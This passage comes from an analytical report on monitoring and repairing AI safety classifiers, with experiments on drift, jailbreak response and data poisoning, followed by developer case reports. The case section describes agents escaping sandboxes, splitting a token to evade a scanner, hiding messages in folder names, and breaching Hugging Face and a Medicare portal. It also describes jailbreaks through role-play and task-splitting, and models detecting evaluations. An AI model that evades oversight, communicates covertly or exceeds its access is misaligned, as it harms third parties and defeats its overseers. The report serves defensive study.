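When the probes cannot be repaired within the budget, the method calls for fine-tuning the classifier itself. Sandoval and Topcu tried this once, on a disinformation episode in which the probes had failed even after 3,720 labels. They trained the classifier on 480 items, with five random seeds, and compared the versions on a larger test set of 2,820 items:

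| System | Violations caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 76.1% | At most 6.9% |
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier with new probes | 78.4% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier with new probes | 79.2% | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning alone caught the most violations but exceeded the limit on over-blocking with four of the five seeds. Adding new probes brought over-blocking within the limit. However, the original classifier also met both requirements on the larger set, with or without new probes. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the earlier failure came from the small test and that the experiment does not show fine-tuning was necessary.

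### Updates triggered by unfamiliar prompts

An operator can also update a classifier whenever it receives a prompt unlike its training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, did this with a classifier based on GPT-2, a small language model. They measure how far a prompt's internal representation f(x) lies from the average safe and the average unsafe training prompt:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

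Here μ_c is the average representation for class c, and Σ describes how representations normally vary around those averages. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances exceeds the 99th percentile for training prompts. An unfamiliar prompt triggers an update with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed.

The researchers tested ten kinds of jailbreak, including prompts in Base64 code and prompts in Zulu. The distance measure flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. The classifier reached its best detection rate on a new kind of jailbreak after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, though one kind took 38 updates. With the same procedure, Llama Guard took a median of four.

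To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the updated classifiers on 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts of the original kind. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of violations caught, FP the number of harmless prompts flagged, and FN the number of violations missed. AdaptiveGuard scored 85%, and its score changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The larger Llama Guard and a version of AdaptiveGuard updated by retraining all its weights both scored 80%.

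An F1 score of 80% may mean that a classifier has stopped distinguishing safe from unsafe prompts. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a classifier that flagged everything would score 1,280 / (1,280 + 314) ≈ 80%. It would also catch every jailbreak, as the fully retrained version did. The updates could plausibly have produced such a classifier, because they contained only jailbreaks. The share of harmless prompts blocked would have been a better measure of forgetting.

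In another test, one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten kinds of jailbreak in turn and caught 100% of the test prompts for each. Yang and colleagues conclude that it remembered the earlier kinds, but they describe testing each kind just after the updates on that kind, so the result doesn't show whether later updates made it forget earlier kinds.

Many unfamiliar prompts on a live service would be harmless. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that the distance measure flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary test prompts, or 3.5%. At the same rate, the invented service would flag about 35,000 harmless requests a day. The experiment's updates used only confirmed jailbreaks, so an operator would need reviewers to sort the flagged requests before training on them.

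### Choosing which examples to relearn

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) triggers an update when any of seven measurements crosses its threshold. One measurement compares the frequencies of short character sequences in old and new comments. Others track the classifier's uncertainty, the share of comments it flags, attacks on people's identity, and missed toxic comments.

On later comments from the Civil Comments dataset, the general text measure reached 0.08, below its threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed had risen by 1.2 points. Both increases triggered an update. The experiment used existing labels to calculate them, but a live service would have to wait for an audit or use a less reliable substitute.

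Each update trains the classifier on 800 recent comments. The target mix is 280 toxic comments that the classifier tends to miss, 200 identity attacks that it is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments that it tends to flag, and 120 comments that it is uncertain about. The harmless comments are meant to keep the classifier from flagging more of everything.

The update raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to challenge classifiers, the share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. Random updates, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, reached 85.0% on Civil Comments and 81.7% on DynaHate. This comparison may be unfair, because the reported error rates imply that the random updates were scored on test sets with a smaller share of toxic comments.

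Calculated from the reported figures, the share of harmless comments that the classifier flagged stayed at about 21% on Civil Comments. On DynaHate it rose from 63% to 71%, so the updated classifier flagged most harmless comments as well as most toxic ones.

Part of the DynaHate gain may have come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifier's threshold on recent comments, aiming to catch 85% of toxic ones, but left the original's unchanged. Resetting the original classifier's threshold the same way would show how much the retraining contributed. They tested both versions only on the new data, so the update's effect on older kinds of comments is unknown.

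### Fast repair from a single example

When an operator has just discovered a jailbreak, it may have only one example to train on. To get more, Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each observed jailbreak, using the same technique for different harmful requests. They tested the approach on six kinds of jailbreak and three chatbot models, with Llama Guard 2 as the safety classifier.

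Fine-tuning the classifier worked best of the five tested ways to use the variants. With one observed example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as a jailbreak that used Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher, more than 15-fold. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well on jailbreaks of the same kind, but much less well on modified ones.

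When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on repeated copies of the observed examples alone, 12% of jailbreaks in the two test sets still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the variants.

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has given it. They point out that fast repair suits misuse that requires many exchanges but is inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. Anthropic relies on a similar distinction in its weapons safeguards. It expects most of the people it is concerned about to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

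### Training on mistaken labels

Retraining a classifier on its own labels can make the rules worse. On the invented service, the classifier would label all 80 new attacks as harmless, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues' weekly self-training avoided this only because their detector already recognised most new jailbreaks.

The safeguard is to get labels from outside the classifier and to test each repair on items that no component has trained on. Sandoval and Topcu did both, but their labels came from another model, so a repair could copy that model's errors and still pass the test. The operator can check for copied errors by having people label part of the test set.

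### Misleading data from attackers

Attackers can also send data that they want the operator to train on. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested such attacks on the rapid-response approach. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier wrongly blocked up to 100% of harmless prompts that had a feature chosen by the attacker. In another version, it missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a chosen trigger.

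How difficult this is for an attacker depends on where the training data comes from. To supply 1% of a random sample of the invented service's traffic, an attacker would have to send about 10,000 requests a day. If the training data came from user reports, a few false reports might be enough. An operator can have people confirm each reported jailbreak, check the variants a model writes from it, and limit how many examples come from one account.

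Testing before release may not reveal the poisoning, because a classifier with a hidden trigger can behave normally on every prompt that lacks the trigger. The operator should also record where each training example came from and keep the previous classifier. If the poisoning is discovered later, the operator can restore that classifier at once, then remove the suspect examples and retrain.

### Over-blocking after an update

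Training on new attacks tends to make a classifier block more harmless requests. All five of Peng and colleagues' methods increased these refusals to some extent. For the fine-tuned classifier, they reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level, and the remaining increase in refusals on their test of ordinary requests was minimal.

Operators sometimes choose to accept over-blocking. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers block some cybersecurity requests that the company considers benign. But a service can tolerate only so much over-blocking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. On the invented service, 0.38% would be 3,800 requests a day. The paper reports lower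 costs and fewer false positives for the new version.

For every update, the operator should set a separate limit on over-blocking that suits its own traffic. Sandoval and Topcu's five-point tolerance would allow the invented service's rate to rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, or about 51,000 harmless requests blocked a day. To measure a much smaller rise, the operator can run the old and new classifiers on the same day's traffic and have people read a random sample of the requests that only the new one blocks.

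### When bad traffic becomes the reference

If a new reference period contains attacks, the alarm treats them as normal. Sandoval and Topcu studied this with five chains of campaigns. After each successful repair, they added the latest campaign to the reference traffic at the share it had reached when the alarm went off, recalibrated the monitor, and started another campaign.

The five chains achieved 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs. Three ended when a repair failed within the label budget. The other two ended because a new campaign caused no alarm. Campaign material made up 54% of the reference traffic when the fraud campaign began in one of these chains, and 43% when a campaign of material harm began in the other. The monitor had detected both kinds of campaign every time when the reference traffic was clean. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the researchers could not tell how much harm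 the classifier was missing.

The standard for accepting a repair can slip in the same way. In the chains, each repair had to leave the catch rate no more than five points below the rate measured after the previous repair. A system that started at 81% could fall to 61% over four repairs and still pass every test.

To prevent this, the operator can permanently keep the original standard and a clean reference sample. It can then run one alarm against recent traffic to detect sudden changes and another against the original sample to detect gradual ones. The second alarm may stay triggered for as long as a known campaign continues, so it can't replace the first. Random audits on a fixed schedule would also provide labels when a new campaign sets off neither alarm.

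## Case reports from AI developers

Developers sometimes publish accounts of safeguards that failed on real systems, describing what changed, who noticed and how they responded. These accounts include details that experiments leave out, such as staff disagreeing about a warning or nobody acting on an alarm. Some cover failures in services that the public was using. Others cover AI agents that exceeded their instructions during the developer's own tests, which ran without many of the public product's safeguards.

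### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that broke this rule. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

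The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The model did well on standard tests before release, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

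The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new training signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would score better on the test because of the fault. Retraining a classifier on its own labels has a similar weakness.

OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after releasing the update, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery before the company withdrew the update. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and another two to remove it.

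OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said behavioural problems could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also admitted it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Both of its best-known failures of 2025 came from its instructions. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, an employee changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a set answer on a political topic. Grok then made controversial statements about genocide in South Africa.

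xAI said that the change violated its internal policies and had bypassed its code review. In the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it promised to publish Grok's system instructions, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automated systems miss. The company gave the time of the change but not the time at which its staff noticed it.

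The second failure came eight weeks later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored outdated instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, sometimes without being asked.

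xAI's staff noticed the bad answers the next morning, at most 13 hours after the update. They disabled Grok's replies when the update had been live for 16 hours. To find the cause, they ran experiments on the instructions, including ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes. These led them to three lines. xAI removed the outdated code and reorganised the system around it.

Other accounts describe an earlier change. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI edited Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users were already complaining of a political tilt when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that another new instruction told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased. In its statement, xAI blamed the outdated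 lines. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed without access to the system.

Publishing the instructions, one of the remedies from May, let outsiders see the weekend's edits but did not prevent the failure. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted on a US senator's website, asked the company how it tested updates before release and whether it had followed a different process for the change in May.

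Probe prompts sent just after the update might have revealed the fault within minutes, but only if they resembled the conversations where it appeared. xAI found that the instructions made Grok reinforce the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. Isolated questions could have missed much of this, so the probes would have had to include whole threads, some of them hateful.

The failure also affected a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme from the July incident, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had changed the instructions again (quoted in Willison, 2025). Removing the original fault did not remove all of its effects, because the incident had changed what the newer model found on the web.

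### Attack requests that looked legitimate

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

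Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and the group got past those refusals in two ways. Its members falsely claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences, like the hypothetical thief who says he has lost access to his own account. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried them out without seeing their overall purpose.

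Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, and some tasks continued over several days. A monitor that tracks an account over time can detect patterns like these, which a classifier that checks one request at a time would miss.

Even weak evidence can add up over an account. Suppose a certain kind of request is only 1.2 times as common among attackers as among honest security testers. One such request reveals almost nothing. If 50 were independent, they would multiply the odds that the account belonged to an attacker by

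1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, the probability that a given account was an attacker's would rise from 0.01% to about 48%. The real increase would be smaller, because honest testers also send long runs of related requests. An attacker could also spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic said after the incident that it was still developing ways to investigate large distributed operations.

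Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and informed affected organisations and the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect them earlier. The role-play kept the group undetected long enough to launch the campaign, but Anthropic's report does not give the campaign's start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate the detection delay.

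Anthropic also estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company based this estimate on its own analysis and could see only what the group did with Claude.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

An AI agent can also get past a check through a series of small steps, without any outside attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples from the company's internal use of the long-running model described at the start.

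In the first case, staff had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step.

The second case is an example of adversarial adaptation by the system that the rules were meant to control. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them again when the program ran. It stated openly in its comments and reasoning that the purpose was to get round the scanner.

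OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the actions seem to bypass a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review them. The company also trained the model to retain instructions for longer.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining ones low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI published no counts, and a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so outsiders can't easily measure the improvement.

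OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate either. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring limited access.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its public products and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. They escaped and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems.

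OpenAI's technical report on the breach lists several warnings. Most involved Artifactory, an internal store where agents could download software. Agents had begun to use it as a message board and as a route to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to exchange messages through Artifactory |
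| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

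The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. Detection theory usually measures performance up to the alarm, but the failure here was a wrong decision after a correct alarm. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that it mattered.

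The early July repair also failed. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory went online. They also started a new message board by hiding their messages in folder names.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's data were affected. The alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that activity, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

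OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act, from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on, and that some of these attempts had earned a reward. A monitor that tracked the rate of probing during training could have raised an alarm before the cybersecurity tests began.

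The failures also clustered. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. Reviewers with limited time could have started with those tasks, as in a stratified audit.

OpenAI stopped the tests, removed Artifactory from the research environment and shut down the models involved. It also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, which had mostly covered internal coding, to training and evaluations. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but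 under a rule like the new one they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alarm was false.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company decided what the monitor covers after learning about the incident, and it does not give a false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, so evidence about the warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

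### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests and that the agent tried other methods until one worked. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

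OpenAI did not notice its agent's access to the Medicare portal for about eight weeks. It found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agent's records presumably showed the portal's refusals from the first day, so the evidence was available before anyone searched for it. The Australian government had not detected the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, 2026).

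On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the message the next day and informed the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

Press reports often give the delay as 84 days, measured from the access to the email. OpenAI didn't know about the access for about the first 58 days, and the email followed about 26 days after it found out. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period, because the second depended on when OpenAI chose to tell the people affected, which is a matter for incident-reporting rules. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

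According to Diario TI, an outside research organisation, Transluce, identified three more cases from May and June in which agents had looked for weaknesses after failing to get information by normal means. The targets were a University of New Mexico digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in, and it linked only the last two cases directly to agents attributed to OpenAI.

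Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July 2026. It said its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems.

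### Comparing the delays

The table lists the date the developer recognised each failure separately from the date of the first public explanation. "Testing" includes failures during internal evaluations.

| Case | Setting | Failure began | Developer recognised it | Detection delay | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Deployment | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | 29 April 2025 |
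| Grok's outdated instructions | Deployment | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July 2025 | At most 13 hours | 11 July 2025 |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Deployment | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | 13 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | 21 July 2026 |
| Medicare portal | Testing | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | About 8 weeks | 24 September 2026 |
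| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | Testing | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | At most 4 months | 30 July 2026 |

Developers recognised the failures caused by OpenAI's and xAI's product updates much sooner than those in testing. Both updates affected many people at once and anyone could see the results, whereas no customer was reading the test agents' output. The updates also changed behaviour suddenly, while the agents' intrusions were a small part of a huge volume of activity. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most.

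For Anthropic's incidents, the table gives only an upper limit, because the company could have found them weeks before disclosing them and spent that time investigating.

The delays also depend on what counts as the start of the failure and as noticing it. An internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, soon after they first did so, but the company took about 55 more days to connect its agents with an attack on someone else. Similarly, a few testers sensed something odd about GPT-4o before its release, but the company as a whole recognised the problem three days after the release.

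### Figures on safeguards in production

Developers publish few figures on how their safeguards perform in ordinary use. One of the most specific is the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers on production traffic, given in the previous section. If 0.1% of that traffic were violations, as on the invented service, correct refusals could account for at most 0.1 percentage points, so at least 0.28 points, or nearly three-quarters of all refusals, would be mistakes. The refusal rate does not measure how many violations got through.

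OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach gives figures for the safeguards in its public products, but these come from tests. When the company ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's system instructions and surrounding software, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases 100-fold or more. OpenAI also ran records from the breach through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it examined.

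A 100-fold reduction can still leave many failures. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs without the safeguards, they would do so in 0.1% with them, or 1,000 times in a million runs. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, since few customers give agents tasks like ExploitGym's, but nobody can calculate it from these tests. Replaying the breach also tests auto-review only on actions that agents took without it. An agent may respond to a check by trying something else, as the long-running model did when it disguised its token.

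### Failures that nobody reports

Developers can report only failures that someone has noticed. OpenAI might never have learned about the Medicare portal if the Hugging Face breach hadn't prompted it to search old records. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign after sustained activity, so it could have missed a similar group that worked more slowly.

Case reports don't show what share of failures people notice, so it is difficult to estimate from them how common failures are. Ten known cases would mean about 20 failures in total if people notice half of them, but about 1,000 if they notice 1%.

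A rise in the number of known cases is just as hard to interpret. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's espionage report with one group label and the company's September 2026 misuse report with 37. Misuse may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts or agent runs the company had examined.

Two independent searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose an operator's own team finds 20 failures and an outside group finds 15, of which 5 are on both lists. The outside group found a quarter of the failures that the team found. If it also found a quarter of all failures, the total is about 15 / 0.25 = 60, and 30 of them are on neither list. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. For AI failures,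 the estimate would probably be too low, because both groups are more likely to find the obvious ones.

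## What practitioners and regulators say about monitoring in practice

NIST asked people who build, run and study deployed AI systems what makes those systems hard to monitor, and Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026. Lawmakers have begun to require some companies to monitor their systems or report serious incidents.

### How NIST collected practitioners' views

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was attended by 33 federal agency staff, another by 26 invited outside experts, and the third by 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of more than 250. NIST also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, so the evidence is older than most of the incidents in the previous section.

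Rao and colleagues sorted this material by thematic coding, which means labelling each statement by its subject:

1. NIST staff drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models and asked for about six categories.
2. At the largest workshop, participants proposed their own categories, then saw NIST's draft and commented on it. NIST revised the draft.
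3. Two reviewers assigned the workshop statements to categories and marked obstacles as gaps (subjects that get too little attention), barriers (known difficulties) or open questions. They labelled excerpts from the papers in the same way.

The final list also has six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Since NIST had asked the language models for about six, the number may partly reflect the request. Rule drift spans several categories. NIST puts drift detection under functionality, misuse under security, and violations of a service's terms under compliance. If a company gave each category to a different team, each team might see only part of the problem.

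A study like this can show which obstacles practitioners perceive, but not how common they are. NIST invited people because they knew about monitoring problems and then asked them to name barriers, so a long list was almost certain. NIST did not test any remedies or record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. NIST also does not report how often the two reviewers agreed.

### No agreed measures

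Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They also wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the findings, highlights barriers including performance degradation and drift.

Without a fixed measure, an operator cannot tell drift from a change in its own methods. If auditors judge single messages in March and whole conversations in June, they will probably find more violations in June even if nothing else has changed. Two companies may also both report a 1% miss rate when one means 1% of all violations and the other means 1% of passed requests. On the invented service, which passes about 998,000 requests a day, the first would be 10 misses a day and the second nearly 10,000.

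Some participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. For example, a team may count the requests a rule blocks instead of auditing the ones it lets through. Audits are harder because labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite.

Probe prompts give a fixed measure, but a model may detect that they are a test. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated. A model that behaves better during tests could pass every probe and still break the rules with real users, so probes should resemble ordinary traffic.

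### Logs split between companies

Many AI products involve at least two companies, a developer that trains the model and a deployer that builds an app on it. The developer may see requests without knowing which of the app's users sent them. The deployer knows its users but may not know that the developer has changed the model. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that developers often learn how people use their models only if deployers monitor use and share what they find.

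Splitting the records also delays statistical alarms. Suppose ten companies each handle a tenth of the invented service's traffic and keep separate logs. In the earlier example, a fall in the catch rate reduced blocks by 80 a day, or 1.8 standard deviations. Each company's blocks would fall by 8 a day from about 198, which is only 0.57 standard deviations because the standard deviation is 14. At the same false-alarm rate per company, a CUSUM alarm would take an average of 37 days instead of 5, and the ten companies together would get ten times as many false alarms.

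Sharing daily counts would solve this problem without anyone sharing conversations. But investigating an alarm usually requires the conversations, and the law may forbid companies from sharing personal data in logs without consent. Developers may also have promised business customers not to share such information.

Records can be incomplete within one company too. Participants described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, where different machines handle parts of the same task. If one log holds an agent's commands and another holds the monitor's verdicts, reviewers need a shared identifier to match them. Employees who use personal AI accounts for work leave no records in their employer's logs.

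### Privacy and aggregated analysis

Auditors need to read users' requests to judge them, but those requests can contain details about people's health, relationships and work. Participants asked how to review logs while preserving privacy. Removing names is not always enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user.

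*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's Clio, which lets analysts browse groups of similar conversations without reading the conversations themselves. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

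Grouping can reveal some kinds of rule drift, since a rapidly growing group may indicate a new mix of requests. Comparing the groups with a safety classifier's verdicts can also reveal classification errors. Anthropic found that its classifiers had sometimes missed violations when Claude was translating, and had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their CVs.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose a similar tool hides every group with fewer than 500 accounts. If 100 accounts send the invented service's 80 new attacks a day, the tool either hides the group or merges it into a larger one, such as "help with account recovery". Lowering the minimum to 50 accounts could reveal the attacks, but it could also reveal a group of 60 employees asking about their company's unannounced merger, and the group's description might be enough to identify the company.

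Clio also cannot determine for certain why somebody made a request, so it would not reveal gaming. The results may not carry over to other services, because their users and models differ.

An operator can combine the two approaches by letting most staff see only groups and allowing a few reviewers to open individual conversations after an alarm. This limits how many people read private text, but the operator has to keep the conversations long enough for reviewers to open them.

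### What is lost when nobody keeps the data

Deleting conversations protects users if someone breaks into the operator's systems. Many of the alarms described earlier can still run on block counts, classifier scores and version histories. But the operator can't relabel old conversations after revising its policy, or run a repaired classifier on them to find out when an attack began.

If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers an attack on day 58, it can't examine the first 28 days, when the attacker was trying out different methods. OpenAI was able to discover its agent's access to the Medicare portal about eight weeks later because it still had the old records.

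A small random sample of requests is useful for measuring common errors but not for reconstructing a rare attack. If the invented service keeps 10,000 of the 30 million requests it receives in a month, or one in 3,000, the sample would contain an average of 0.8 of the 2,400 requests in that month's new attack. There is a 45% chance that it would contain none. The operator could also keep every request that scored near the threshold or came from an account under review, but it would still lose low-scoring attacks from new accounts.

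Anyone can download an open-weight model. When people run it on their own machines, the developer receives no requests, scores or appeals, so it may have no data to delete. It also cannot measure adherence, because it has no sample of traffic to audit. The model still has its trained refusals, but users can weaken them through further training, and they do not have to run the developer's classifiers. The developer can test its own copy and look for reports of misuse, but it cannot make people install a repaired version. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

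### People, costs and what follows an alarm

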